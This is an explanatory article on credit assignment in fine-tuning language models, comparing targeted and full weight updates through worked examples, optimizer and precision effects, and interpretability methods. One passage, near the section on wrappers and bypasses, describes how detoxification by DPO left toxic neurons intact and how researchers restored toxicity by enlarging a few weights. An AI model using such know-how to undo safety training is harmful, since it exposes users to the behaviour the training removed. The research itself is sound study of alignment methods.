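# Credit assignment in fine-tuning: correcting only the weights responsible for an error, or all the weights that contributed

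## What does it mean to say that a weight is responsible for an error?

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which parts of a system should change, and by how much, after a good or bad result. In machine learning, the system is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers commonly correct a trained network by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a small, chosen set of examples. This may change every weight that influenced the wrong answer. A smaller line of research tries to find the weights responsible for the mistake and change only those, in the hope that the correction will carry over to new prompts without affecting the network's other abilities. This requires a definition of responsibility, and researchers use several that conflict.

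*Constructive Circuit Amplification* (Prakash, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the same weights produce both a right and a wrong solution to a school arithmetic problem. Gemma-2-9b-Instruct, a Google language model with about nine billion weights, works on a problem about 67 fourth graders, 38 of them girls. It writes its solution one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time and correctly finds that 29 are boys. It then writes that six girls were absent, "but". Continuing with "the" leads to the right answer, while continuing with "no" leads to a wrong one. The model gets the problem right when it always takes its highest-scoring token; the wrong solution came from a run that drew tokens with some randomness.

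A trainer who wants to make that "no" less likely can choose which of nine billion weights to change. The weights stay the same from prompt to prompt, while the activations, the values that the network computes internally, vary with the input. The trainer also needs a measure of error, called the loss, which here can be the model's score for "no" minus its score for "the". The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss changes when that weight changes slightly, and a training step moves weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. A full update may change every weight, while a targeted update is restricted to the weights that the trainer holds responsible. Researchers often group weights into components, such as a single neuron or an attention head (a unit that carries information from one position in the text to another).

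### Parts of the network, steps of the answer

Prakash and colleagues had to find the decisive token before they could look for components. The right and wrong solutions first differ at the punctuation mark after "girls", which is a comma in one and a full stop in the other. That difference is harmless, because the model still finishes the problem correctly when given the wrong solution up to the full stop. So they lengthened the excerpt one token at a time, letting the model complete it with its highest-scoring tokens, until the final answer became wrong at the token "no". They define a token as pivotal if the model finishes correctly from the tokens before it but incorrectly once it is included.

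Finding the token responsible for an error is temporal credit assignment, and finding the components responsible is structural credit assignment. Tavakoli (2021), in *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, defines the temporal problem as dividing credit for the outcome of a sequence among its actions, and the structural problem as dividing credit for one action among the internal parts or decisions that could have produced it. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the structural problem more narrowly for neural networks, as assigning credit or blame to individual parameters, and does not cover it.

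The temporal problem still arises in training language models. According to *How Much, Then Where* (2026), models learning to carry out long tasks usually receive a single signal at the end, and standard training methods apply it to every turn and token. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) groups the proposed remedies by the unit that receives the credit: a token, a segment of reasoning, a whole turn, or one of several cooperating models.

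*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes how temporal credit assignment can be turned mathematically into structural credit assignment by unrolling a network that runs through time, so that each time step is treated as another layer. The distinction still matters to someone correcting a language model, because the model uses the same weights at every token. A trainer who knows that the solution went wrong at "no" knows where to measure the loss, but can rule out almost none of the nine billion weights.

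### Minsky's problem and Widrow's principle

In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky (1961) described what is still called the credit-assignment problem for learning machines. A machine playing chess makes a vast number of internal decisions before the game ends in a win or a loss. Minsky asked whether, if there were a million decisions, each could be given a millionth of the credit. He answered that this works only where the connections being adjusted are sufficiently independent of one another, and that machines with such connections are correspondingly weak at solving problems.

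Minsky used the example of a program by Friedberg that tried to learn to write 64-instruction programs for a simple simulated computer. After each success, it strengthened the individual instruction at each location. It learned some extremely simple tasks, but took on the order of a thousand times longer than chance would have. Minsky attributed the failure to how the program assigned credit. He argued that credit for a working program belongs to functional groups of instructions, such as subroutines, and that a single instruction has little merit of its own. For the same reason, it is doubtful that a single weight can be blamed for an error.

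Backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams brought to wide notice in 1986, made networks with many layers trainable by computing the gradient for every weight. Ananthaswamy writes in *Whose Fault Is it Anyway?* that the algorithm apportions blame for an error to each parameter and then adjusts each one very slightly. Abram Demski writes in *The Credit Assignment Problem* that it turns feedback on the whole system into feedback on each part. That is enough to improve a network without settling which weights are responsible for an error.

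A second root of the subject is the minimal disturbance principle, which came out of Bernard Widrow's work on early neural networks. Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, state it as a rule for training: reduce the error on the present example while disturbing the responses already learned as little as possible. Their simplest case is a unit that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. If **x** is the list of inputs and ε the gap between the desired and actual output, the shortest change of weights that closes the gap is

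Δ**w** = ε**x** / |**x**|²

This change moves every weight whose input is not zero. Suppose a unit has two inputs, both equal to 1, and its output is too low by 2. The formula adds 1 to each weight, a change of length √2, or about 1.4. Adding 2 to the first weight alone also corrects the output, but that change has length 2, so the correction that touches fewer weights is larger by this measure. Which correction disturbs the unit's other outputs less depends on the other inputs it has to handle. With inputs 1 and −1, the spread-out correction leaves the output unchanged, while the concentrated one shifts it by 2. With inputs 0 and 1, the spread-out correction shifts the output by 1, and the concentrated one leaves it unchanged.

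Widrow's group also built an early version of the targeted update. In their Madaline network, several such units each vote +1 or −1 and the majority decides. If the answer should be +1 and three of five units vote −1, the training rule changes only the one of the three whose sum is closest to zero, because its vote takes the smallest weight change to reverse. Widrow and Lehr describe the policy as "Assign responsibility to the Adaline or Adalines that can most easily assume it" (an Adaline is one of the voting units). The other two units were wrong by a wider margin, but the rule leaves them unchanged. It assigns responsibility for making the correction without determining which unit caused the error. Widrow and Lehr say that backpropagation, which changes all the weights, follows the same principle, so the principle does not by itself favour targeted updates over full ones.

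### Four tests that can disagree

A trainer who calls a weight responsible for an error may be using any of four tests. A weight meets the contribution test if it influenced the wrong output, and the sensitivity test if a small change in it would reduce the error. It meets the counterfactual test if replacing it, or an activation that depends on it, would have prevented the error. It meets the reference test if it differs from its value in a model that gets the answer right.

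These meanings of "responsible" can differ even in a model with only three weights. Suppose the model multiplies three activations by the weights A, B and C and adds the products, and a positive total means the wrong answer. In the example below, the total is 5, so the answer is wrong.

| Weight | Value | Activation | Contribution to the total | Change in the total per unit change in the weight | Total if the weight is set to zero |
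|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 (still wrong) |
| B | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 (still wrong) |
| C | −0.3 | 10 | −3 | 10 | 8 (still wrong) |

By contribution, A and B are responsible, since they pushed the total up. By sensitivity, C is responsible, because the total is ten times as sensitive to C as to A or B, although C was the only weight that moved the total towards the right answer. By the counterfactual test, with zero as the replacement, no single weight is responsible, but A and B are responsible as a pair, because removing both would have prevented the error. The result of the reference test depends on the reference chosen. A model with A at −2, one with B at −2 and one with C at −0.9 all reach a total of −1, which is right, but the weight held responsible is different for each reference.

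The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is a rule for dividing shared blame. Each part's share is the difference it makes when added, averaged over every order in which the parts could have been added. For the wrong answer in this example, A and B each get half the blame and C gets none. That seems fair as an account of what caused the error, but it is an odd guide to correcting it, because C needs to fall by only a little more than 0.5 to correct the answer, while A or B alone would have to fall by more than 5.

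People who build repair tools have faced the same conflict. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, score sensitivity and contribution separately, reasoning that the weight with the most influence is not necessarily the cause of the misbehaviour.

Of the four, the counterfactual test comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by a cause, and it is unusually well suited to networks. Demski points out that an agent learning to act never finds out what reward a different action would have brought, whereas a researcher can rerun a network with one activation altered. The researcher must choose a replacement value, though. Zero, an average over many inputs and the value from a correct run are all reasonable choices, and they can lead to different conclusions about what is responsible. Prakash and colleagues instead double the outputs of components and keep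 the ones whose amplification favours the right token. These components are responsible for the correct reasoning, and the method does not require them to have contributed to the error.

### Why there is seldom a correct version to compare with

In ordinary software, the reference test is often the natural one because a programmer wrote a line, a specification describes what the line should do, and the bug is the difference. Sohn and colleagues ask whether a trained network can contain a fault in this sense. They note that people introduce the faults in code, whereas a network's misbehaviour emerges from training and its builders expect some of it. They leave the question open, but it created a practical problem for their experiments. No person introduced the network's errors, so nobody can compile a benchmark of their documented causes. Sohn and colleagues stopped training early to produce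 networks with plenty of mistakes, and also used the mistakes that remain after full training. In both cases, there is no list of bad weights to check the repair tool's guesses against.

Comparing the model with a second, correct one would not show which weights are responsible for an error, because two separately trained models can give the same answers even if every weight differs. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the numbers at those positions but not what the network computes. A layer of *n* neurons has *n*! such arrangements (more than three million for ten neurons). In networks whose neurons pass on positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also has no effect on the output.

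Comparing a faulty model's weights with a correct model's makes more sense when one model was derived from the other. The reference can be a copy saved before fine-tuning introduced the error, or the original of a model in which a researcher deliberately planted one. Even then, the comparison shows every weight that changed, and many of those changes may be unrelated to the error.

### Shared knowledge and shared weights

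In a comment under *Introducing Transluce*, a founders' letter from an AI research lab, a user reports that a Llama model answered zero when asked how many r's there are in "berry". Using the lab's tool, the user found active clusters of neurons related to currency and Indian cities (the rupee is written "Rs") and suppressed them. The model then answered two. This is one anecdote, without controls, but it shows why responsibility is hard to assign. The neurons pass a counterfactual test for this error, because suppressing them changed the answer, but nothing suggests that they are defective. The model presumably needs them to answer questions about prices in Mumbai. The fault, if there is one, may lie in whatever let them become active on a spelling question, or in the weak competing signal from the letters themselves.

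This is the problem of one weight serving many tasks. It also occurs in larger structures within language models. Prakash and colleagues cite earlier work showing that different tasks reuse the same subcircuits, where a circuit is a sparse set of components that together carry out a task. The converse problem is one piece of knowledge spread over many weights. No single weight then passes the counterfactual test, as with A and B above, and a search for the smallest responsible group may find several groups that do equally well.

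"The weights responsible" may not identify particular weights until someone specifies the input, the test, the replacement value and the size of the group. Even then, more than one set of weights may qualify, and the answer may change with the next prompt. How much this matters depends on how separate the functions in real networks are. If most abilities are in fairly separate components, the tests will tend to agree, and Minsky's remedy of giving credit to functional groups becomes practical. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has proposed assigning credit to components directly. If functions overlap heavily, any choice of weights will be partly a matter of convention.

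### Three separate claims

The hope behind targeted updates rests on three claims. The first is that faults can be located, meaning that some procedure can identify the weights responsible under a stated test better than chance. The second is that targeted updates cause less forgetting. Interference is any change in behaviour on inputs the correction was not meant to affect, and forgetting is harmful interference. The third is that targeted updates generalise better, so the correction also holds on prompts the trainer did not use.

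Evidence that a method limits damage, locates the fault or generalises well is only weak evidence that it does either of the other two. Widrow's voting rule is designed to limit damage, not to find a fault. Freezing most of a model's weights at random would also restrict how far its behaviour can drift, so a low rate of forgetting does not show that anyone found the right weights. Locating the fault does not guarantee generalisation either. A trainer might identify exactly the components that favoured "no" after "6 girls were absent, but" and yet improve the model only on that sentence. Updating all the weights on well-chosen examples might teach the general skill without locating the fault.

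Generalisation also comes in degrees. The fourth-grader problem belongs to GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of 100 problem templates with 50 instances of each. A new prompt from this benchmark can be a familiar problem with its details changed. That is a much easier test than an unfamiliar problem, or a problem in a different subject that invites the same kind of error.

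## How does ordinary fine-tuning spread a correction over the weights?

A full update may change every weight, but by different amounts. Backpropagation computes a gradient for each weight, a rule called the optimizer turns the gradients into changes, and the computer rounds the new weights to numbers it can store. Each step affects how much of a correction a weight receives.

### How backpropagation divides the error

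The last layer of a simplified language model computes a score for each token by multiplying a list of activations by weights and adding the products. For the problem about the absent fourth graders, the loss is the score for "no" minus the score for "the". The error signal at each of the layer's outputs is the rate at which the loss changes with that token's score, which is +1 for "no", −1 for "the" and 0 for every other token.

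The gradient for a weight is the error signal at its output times the activation at its input. If the weight Wᵢⱼ carries activation xⱼ to output i, and δᵢ is the error signal there, then

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢxⱼ

If an activation is 3, the gradient is 3 for its weight to "no" and −3 for its weight to "the". Gradient descent, the simplest optimizer, multiplies each gradient by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight to "no" falls by 0.03 and the weight to "the" rises by 0.03. Weights to other tokens don't change, and neither do weights whose activation is zero.

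Backpropagation also computes error signals for earlier layers. To find the signal at activation xⱼ, it multiplies each output's error signal by the weight that connects xⱼ to that output, and adds the products. In this case, the sum is the weight from xⱼ to "no" minus the weight from xⱼ to "the", so it is positive if a higher activation would favour "no". If the activation came out of a nonlinear function, backpropagation also multiplies the sum by the slope of that function. The result is the error signal at the output of the layer below, and the procedure repeats back to the first layer. A language model applies the same weights at every position, so the gradient for a weight is the product of its input activation and the error signal at its output, summed over all positions.

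The product δᵢxⱼ differs from the weight's contribution to the output, Wᵢⱼxⱼ, so the sensitivity and contribution tests gave different results for weight C in the three-weight example.

A full update already changes some weights more than others, in proportion to how sensitive the error is to each. But it doesn't account for the effect on inputs outside the current batch. Two weights with the same activation and error signal get the same change, even if a thousand other prompts depend on one of them and none on the other.

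### Three smallest corrections

Sensitivity alone does not determine how much of the correction each weight receives. Suppose a unit computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and its output is too high by 1. Any pair of changes corrects the output if twice the change in w₁ plus the change in w₂ equals −1. Which of these corrections is smallest depends on how one measures size.

| Quantity to keep small | Change in w₁ | Change in w₂ | Matching training rule |
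|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the squared changes | −0.4 | −0.2 | Gradient descent |
| Sum of the absolute changes | −0.5 | 0 | Change only the most sensitive weight |
| Largest single change | −1/3 | −1/3 | Move every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of its gradient |

Gradient descent changes the two weights in the ratio 2 to 1, the ratio of their gradients, which gives the same result as Widrow's formula. Minimizing the sum of absolute changes puts the whole correction on w₁, where the same change has twice the effect. Minimizing the largest change changes both weights by the same amount. Which correction disturbs the unit's other outputs least depends on the other inputs it receives.

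The weight that most affects the output need not be the faulty one either. Suppose both weights equal 1 in a correct version of the unit, but w₂ equals 2 in the faulty version. On inputs (2, 1), the faulty unit gives 4 instead of 3. By the reference test, w₂ is responsible, but the output is more sensitive to w₁. Lowering w₁ by 0.5 corrects this output, but the unit now gives 0.5 instead of 1 on inputs (1, 0), where it used to be right, and still gives 2 instead of 1 on inputs (0, 1).

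Gradient descent also moves w₁ more than w₂, which is a milder version of the same mistake. A second training example would help more than a different rule. With inputs (0, 1), w₁ has no influence on the output, so only w₂ changes. Training on both examples for long enough brings both weights to 1 without a step to identify which weight was wrong.

### Adam and the loss of proportion

Developers rarely train language models with plain gradient descent. They generally use Adam or a close variant, AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight. Adam keeps two running averages per weight: m, the average of its recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. Leaving out minor corrections, it changes the weight by

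−η m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the gradient for a weight stays at 2 from step to step, m is 2 and √v is also 2, so the weight moves by η. If the gradient stays at 0.001, the weight again moves by about η. In the two-weight example, Adam would move both weights equally, which is the even spread in the last row of the table.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, take the learning rate as the typical size of an Adam step in stable training and ten times the learning rate as the upper limit under common default settings. Steps can be much smaller when the gradient for a weight keeps changing sign, because m stays close to zero while √v does not. Adam therefore moves weights further when their gradients point the same way from batch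 to batch, and largely ignores how big those gradients are. As a result, the update loses much of the proportion that backpropagation gave it, and weights with a slight but steady influence on the error move as far as weights with a strong one.

### Small subnetworks in reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from answers that the trainer supplies, changes most of the weights, which is roughly what we would expect from an optimizer that gives nearly every weight a step of similar size. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the ones that score well more likely, changes far fewer. The paper compared publicly released models before and after training and counted a weight as unchanged if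 its two values differed by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning had left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning only 6% to 15%.

Almost every weight matrix had a similar share of the changed weights, though *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that most changes were in the middle layers. It also reports that the share of unchanged weights falls as training goes on.

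Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether training only the changed weights was enough. After a full training run, they went back to the original model and repeated the training on the same data, freezing every weight that had not changed in the first run. They tried this with DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and with PRIME, which trains on the model's own answers and also scores intermediate steps. The restricted run raised the average score from 40.3 to 41.9 with DPO, and from 69.8 to 72.2 on a set of mathematics problems with PRIME.

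The two runs also ended with nearly the same weights, with 94.0% matching for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. This is less striking than it sounds, because weights outside the mask had barely moved in the full run and could not move in the restricted one. The researchers also report a 100% match when differences of up to 0.0001 count as equal, but that tolerance is ten times looser than the one they used to decide which weights had changed.

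Different training runs tended to change the same weights. Two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with about 37% expected by chance. Balashov (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models*, also reports that 5% to 30% of weights changed, and that in the PRIME run 20% changed, 8% changed and reverted, and 72% were untouched. These figures match the earlier ones so closely that the paper should not count as an independent replication.

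Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the small subnetworks to training data that resembles what the model already writes. About 90% of the weights stayed the same when they used supervised fine-tuning to train a model on correct answers it had generated itself, compared with only about 7% when they used DPO on answers unlike the model's own. So the share of weights that change does not depend only on whether the method is reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. The result does not explain why most weights would stay exactly the same, since backpropagation would normally give each of them at least a small gradient.

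### Changes too small to store

The likely answer is the way computers store the weights. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. The gap between neighbouring numbers in this format grows with their size. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), which studies models that control robots, puts the gap at between 1/256 and 1/128 of the weight's size. Rounding to the nearest number therefore cancels any change smaller than 1/512 of the weight.

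Near 0.1, storable numbers are about 0.0005 apart, so a weight that starts exactly on one has to move by about 0.00024 before its stored value changes. Miahi and Belilovsky used a learning rate of 0.000003, which they regard as typical of reinforcement learning. If each step moves the weight by the learning rate, it would need about 80 steps in the same direction. These steps can add up only if the trainer keeps a second copy of the weights in a more precise 32-bit format. Without that copy, rounding cancels every step and the weight never moves. In one robot model, a change of 0.00001 is too small to change 88% of the weights in the part that produces actions.

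Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured the same updates in 32-bit and bfloat16 precision while training a 30-billion-weight model. More than 99.4% of the weights changed at each step in the 32-bit copy, but only 0.6% to 0.7% changed after conversion to bfloat16, and less than 0.1% changed in an 8-bit format. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights had a nonzero gradient. These figures suggest that reinforcement learning adjusts almost all the weights rather than selecting a few, and that the storage format hides most of the changes.

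As this explanation predicts, the subnetwork disappears with higher precision or larger steps. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their training in a 32-bit format. The resulting models performed identically, but unchanged weights were no longer the majority. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised the learning rate, and most of the unchanged weights began to change. They also criticise the fixed tolerance of 0.00001, because the gap between storable numbers depends on the size of the weight. With a test suited to bfloat16, they still found more weights unchanged after reinforcement learning (36% to 92%) than after supervised fine-tuning (0.6% to 18.8%), though the figures were lower for some of the newer models.

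One reason for the contrast is that reinforcement learning uses smaller learning rates, since larger ones make it unstable. Another may be that its steps cancel out. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, compared each new gradient with the running average of earlier ones, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The similarity was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. A weight that moves back and forth takes much longer to reach the next storable number than one that keeps moving the same way.

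The same paper shows that the choice of optimizer strongly affects how many weights change. With AdamW, reinforcement learning left 91.3% of the weights of Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-weight model, unchanged. With plain gradient descent and a much larger learning rate, it left 99.99% unchanged. Average scores on mathematics and science tests were about the same (69.5 with AdamW and 70.0 with gradient descent, when answers could run to about 8,000 tokens). Adding a running average of gradients to gradient descent did not change the share of unchanged weights, but dividing by √v lowered it to 86.5%. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that this division enlarges small changes that rounding would otherwise cancel. These shares again depend on the fixed tolerance, so the exact values are uncertain, but the difference between the optimizers is very large.

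### Is there anything special about the weights that change?

Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation. They compared five training runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with the 37% to 47% expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along the rows and columns of the weight matrices. The researchers attribute the pattern to the structure the model acquired in its original training, which steers small updates away from the most influential directions in each matrix.

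To test this, Zhu and colleagues rotated or rearranged the weights in selected layers so that the model still computed the same thing. The overlap between runs fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere. This shows that the pattern depends on the particular way the weights encode the computation. The test does not cleanly separate their explanation from rounding, because a rotation also changes which weights are small, and small weights are the ones whose stored values change most easily. They also found that small weights were over-represented among those that changed.

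Weights other than the ones fine-tuning normally changes can do the same job. The retraining experiment had no control with randomly chosen weights, but Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) included one in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*. They drew 20 random masks, each leaving 1% of the weights free to change, and nearly all the resulting models matched or beat reinforcement learning on all the weights. Any two masks had only about 1% of their trainable weights in common. Performance fell sharply once only about 0.01% of the weights could change.

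The experiment covers models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights on mathematics and a sorting task. The masked runs used learning rates at least a hundred times higher than the full runs, and their training collapsed more often. Even so, the experiment undermines the inference that weights are responsible because they changed and retraining them is enough. A weight may have a useful gradient but keep its stored value because the step is too small relative to the weight to change it.

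### Strengthened circuits, wrappers and bypasses

Small changes to many weights may strengthen a computation that the model already performs or block one, so counting the changed weights does not show what the changes do. Three studies from 2023 and 2024 examined the internal mechanisms of models before and after fine-tuning, and each found that the original mechanisms were still there.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how a model keeps track of which object is in which box. They found the circuit for this task in a Llama model with seven billion weights and looked for it in versions that others had fine-tuned, including some trained on arithmetic. Mostly the same circuit performed the task in all of them. When the researchers ran only the original model's circuit inside the fine-tuned versions, it did better than the whole original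 model. Fine-tuning had improved how the existing circuit handled information about position, without building a new one. Prakash and colleagues later based constructive circuit amplification on this finding, reasoning that if full fine-tuning works by strengthening a circuit, a trainer might find the circuit and strengthen it directly.

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with small models trained on artificial tasks, where they knew what abilities a model had before fine-tuning. An ability that fine-tuning seemed to have removed was usually still present beneath a minimal transformation, which they called a wrapper. Further training on a related task brought the ability back after only a few steps. A trainer who checked only the model's answers would have thought the underlying computation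 had changed.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues described a similar result for a harmful behaviour. They identified neurons in GPT-2 medium, a small language model, whose outputs promote toxic words. They then used DPO to make the model less toxic. The weights through which those neurons promote toxic words hardly changed. Small changes elsewhere shifted the model's activations so that these neurons activated less often. The researchers made the model toxic again by enlarging the weights that switch on a few of the neurons.

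The reference test, which here would search for weights that differ from the original model's, would have missed the toxic neurons' output weights almost completely. Under the counterfactual test, those weights are an obvious place to look. Gradient-based training creates no pressure to remove a harmful component if a slight change upstream stops it from affecting the loss. Widrow's voting rule is similar, since it also makes the correction where the least change is needed.

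In the later paper *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues found that switching off the toxic neurons directly did not reproduce the full effect of DPO. Training had done more than bypass a few bad neurons, since much of the reduction in toxicity came from small shifts in many other neurons, some of which pushed the output away from toxic language. These studies used small or old models and narrow tasks, so they do not establish how often fine-tuning a current model strengthens, covers or bypasses what was there before.

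### Settling the activations before changing the weights

All the methods so far compute the gradients while holding the network's activations at the values that produced the error. In *Inferring Neural Activity Before Plasticity as a Foundation for Learning Beyond Backpropagation* (Nature Neuroscience, 2024), Song, Millidge and colleagues propose prospective configuration, in which the network first settles into the activations it should have after learning, and only then changes its weights to make those activations more likely. They argue that this describes learning in the brain better than backpropagation does, and that it causes less interference.

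They give the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day, the bear has an injured ear and can't hear the water, but it still smells the salmon. It should stop expecting the sound but keep expecting the smell.

A network with three weights can show the difference. Its input is 1, which represents the sight of the river. One weight connects the input to a hidden activation, and the other two connect that activation to the predictions for sound and smell. All three weights are 1, so both predictions are 1. The correct values are 0 for sound and 1 for smell.

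Only the sound prediction is wrong. Backpropagation lowers the weight from the hidden activation to the sound and, by the same amount, the weight from the river to the hidden activation. The smell prediction also depends on that second weight, so it falls too, even though it was right. For small steps, it falls by half as much as the sound prediction.

Predictive coding, one of the models that follow the new principle, begins by fixing the outputs at their correct values of 0 and 1. The hidden activation then moves to wherever the sum of squared mismatches is smallest. The input calls for a hidden activation of 1, the missing sound for 0 and the smell for 1, so it settles at their average, 2/3. Each weight then changes in proportion to the mismatch at its output times the activation at its input:

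| Weight | Change under backpropagation | Change under predictive coding |
|---|---|---|
| River to hidden activation | −1 | −1/3 |
| Hidden activation to sound | −1 | −4/9 |
| Hidden activation to smell | 0 | +2/9 |

The optimizer would multiply all of these by the learning rate. The weight to the smell prediction increases, which offsets most of the effect of the lower hidden activation. For small steps, the smell prediction now drops by only one seventh as much as the sound prediction. Backpropagation would also start to correct the smell prediction, but only on the next step, after the first step had made it wrong.

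This protection depends on the training example including the correct smell. The calculation would not protect the bear's expectations about forests unless the example also included forests. Someone who corrects a language model on one prompt is usually worried about abilities that the prompt does not exercise, and the settling phase has no target values for those abilities. Settling also takes many rounds of computation for each example, and Song and colleagues tested the idea on networks far smaller than a modern language model.

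## How are the responsible weights found, and how is the update confined to them?

A targeted update requires a signal for choosing the weights and a way to change them without changing the others. These choices are largely independent. One trainer might pick weights by their gradients and freeze everything else, while another finds a layer by experiment and rewrites it with a formula. A good result from either combination doesn't show whether the choice of weights or the restriction on the update was responsible.

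### Gradients and contributions

The measure of sensitivity that takes the least compute is the size of the gradient, |∂L/∂w|. One forward and one backward pass give it for every weight, which takes about as much compute as a training step. It typically errs by picking a weight that offers an easy correction instead of the faulty one, as happened with w₁ in the two-weight example. It also depends on how the network is scaled. The rescaling described earlier doubles a neuron's incoming weights and halves its outgoing ones without changing the network's output. This halves the gradients of the incoming weights and doubles those of the outgoing ones, so gradient size can select different weights in two networks that behave identically.

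The forward contribution, *wx*, is the weight times its input activation. It corresponds to the contribution test and can be computed with only a forward pass, but it does not depend on the error. A weight that adds 4 to the score of every token contributes a lot to each score but has no effect on which token scores highest.

Multiplying a weight *w* by its gradient δ*x* gives the weight's contribution *wx* times the error signal δ at its output. This product estimates how much the loss would fall if the weight were set to zero, and rescaling the neuron doesn't change it. The estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate as the weight moves to zero, which is often wrong for large weights.

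### Fisher information

Gradients can cancel when a trainer averages them over many examples. If a weight has a gradient of 3 on one prompt and −3 on another, the average is zero, although both answers depend on the weight. Fisher information avoids this by squaring before averaging:

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂wᵢ)²

Here p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to answer y on input x, and the average is over many inputs, with answers drawn from the model's own probabilities. A high value means a small change in the weight would change those probabilities a lot. The calculation squares each example's gradient separately, so it takes more computation than an ordinary averaged gradient. Many implementations instead use the answers in the training data, which is simpler but measures something different.

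Fisher information is poor at identifying the weights responsible for confident mistakes. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, gives the wrong one a probability of 0.99, and has a weight with an activation of 2 that feeds the wrong answer's score. The weight's Fisher information on this prompt is only 0.99 × 0.01 × 2², or about 0.04, because answers drawn from the model almost always match its prediction. The gradient of the usual training loss, which penalizes a low probability on the right answer, is 1.98. Fisher information is more useful for marking the weights that existing abilities depend on, so that a correction can avoid them. It is usually computed for each weight separately, so it misses cases where changes to two weights would offset each other.

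### Swapping activations between runs

Activation patching is a direct form of the counterfactual test. The researcher runs the network on two similar prompts, one it answers correctly and one it answers incorrectly, and records the activations from the correct run. The researcher then repeats the incorrect run with one activation replaced by its value from the correct run. If the answer becomes correct, that activation passes the test.

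Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a variant called causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first ran the model normally on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". They then ran it again with random noise added to the values that represent "The Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring the activation at one layer and one token position to its value from the normal run. The increase in the probability of "Seattle" measures how much that activation matters. In GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, some of the strongest effects came from the middle layers at the last token of the subject, especially from feed-forward layers, which process each position separately.

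Restoring layer outputs one at a time takes many runs. A 48-layer model reading a ten-token prompt has 480 of them, and each needs a separate run. Testing nine billion weights individually would take nine billion runs, so researchers usually test larger components. Attribution patching is an approximation that needs far less computation. It multiplies the difference between an activation's two recorded values by the gradient for that activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of restoring every activation, but the approximation can fail where the network responds to large changes very differently from small ones.

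An activation can pass the test even if the faulty weight is in an earlier layer, because restoring the output of a middle layer also restores everything that earlier layers contributed to it. Backup components can cause the opposite mistake. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) reports attention heads in GPT-2 small that take over when researchers disable the heads that normally do the job. Removing a head that the model relies on may therefore leave the answer unchanged.

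### Splitting the weights themselves

All these signals take the weights or components as given, although one weight may serve several mechanisms. A weight of 5 could consist of 3 that helps with prices in rupees and 2 that helps with spelling. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which tries to recover such parts. It writes the network's full list of weights as a sum of lists of the same length:

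W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

Training adjusts the parts until they add up to the original weights, each input needs only a few of them, and each part is as simple as possible. To estimate how much the network uses a part on a given input, the method multiplies the part's share of each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight and adds the products. It then runs the network with only the most important parts and penalises any difference from the original output.

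In this basic form, every part is as large as the network, so 100 parts take 100 times the memory. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* tested the method on three toy models, including one whose representations spread across layers. Its suggested next steps include reducing the computing resources the method needs and making it less sensitive to training settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) addressed both in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Their method splits each weight matrix into many small pieces and trains an auxiliary network to predict which pieces an input needs. During training, it shrinks the pieces predicted to be unnecessary by random amounts and penalises any change in the output.

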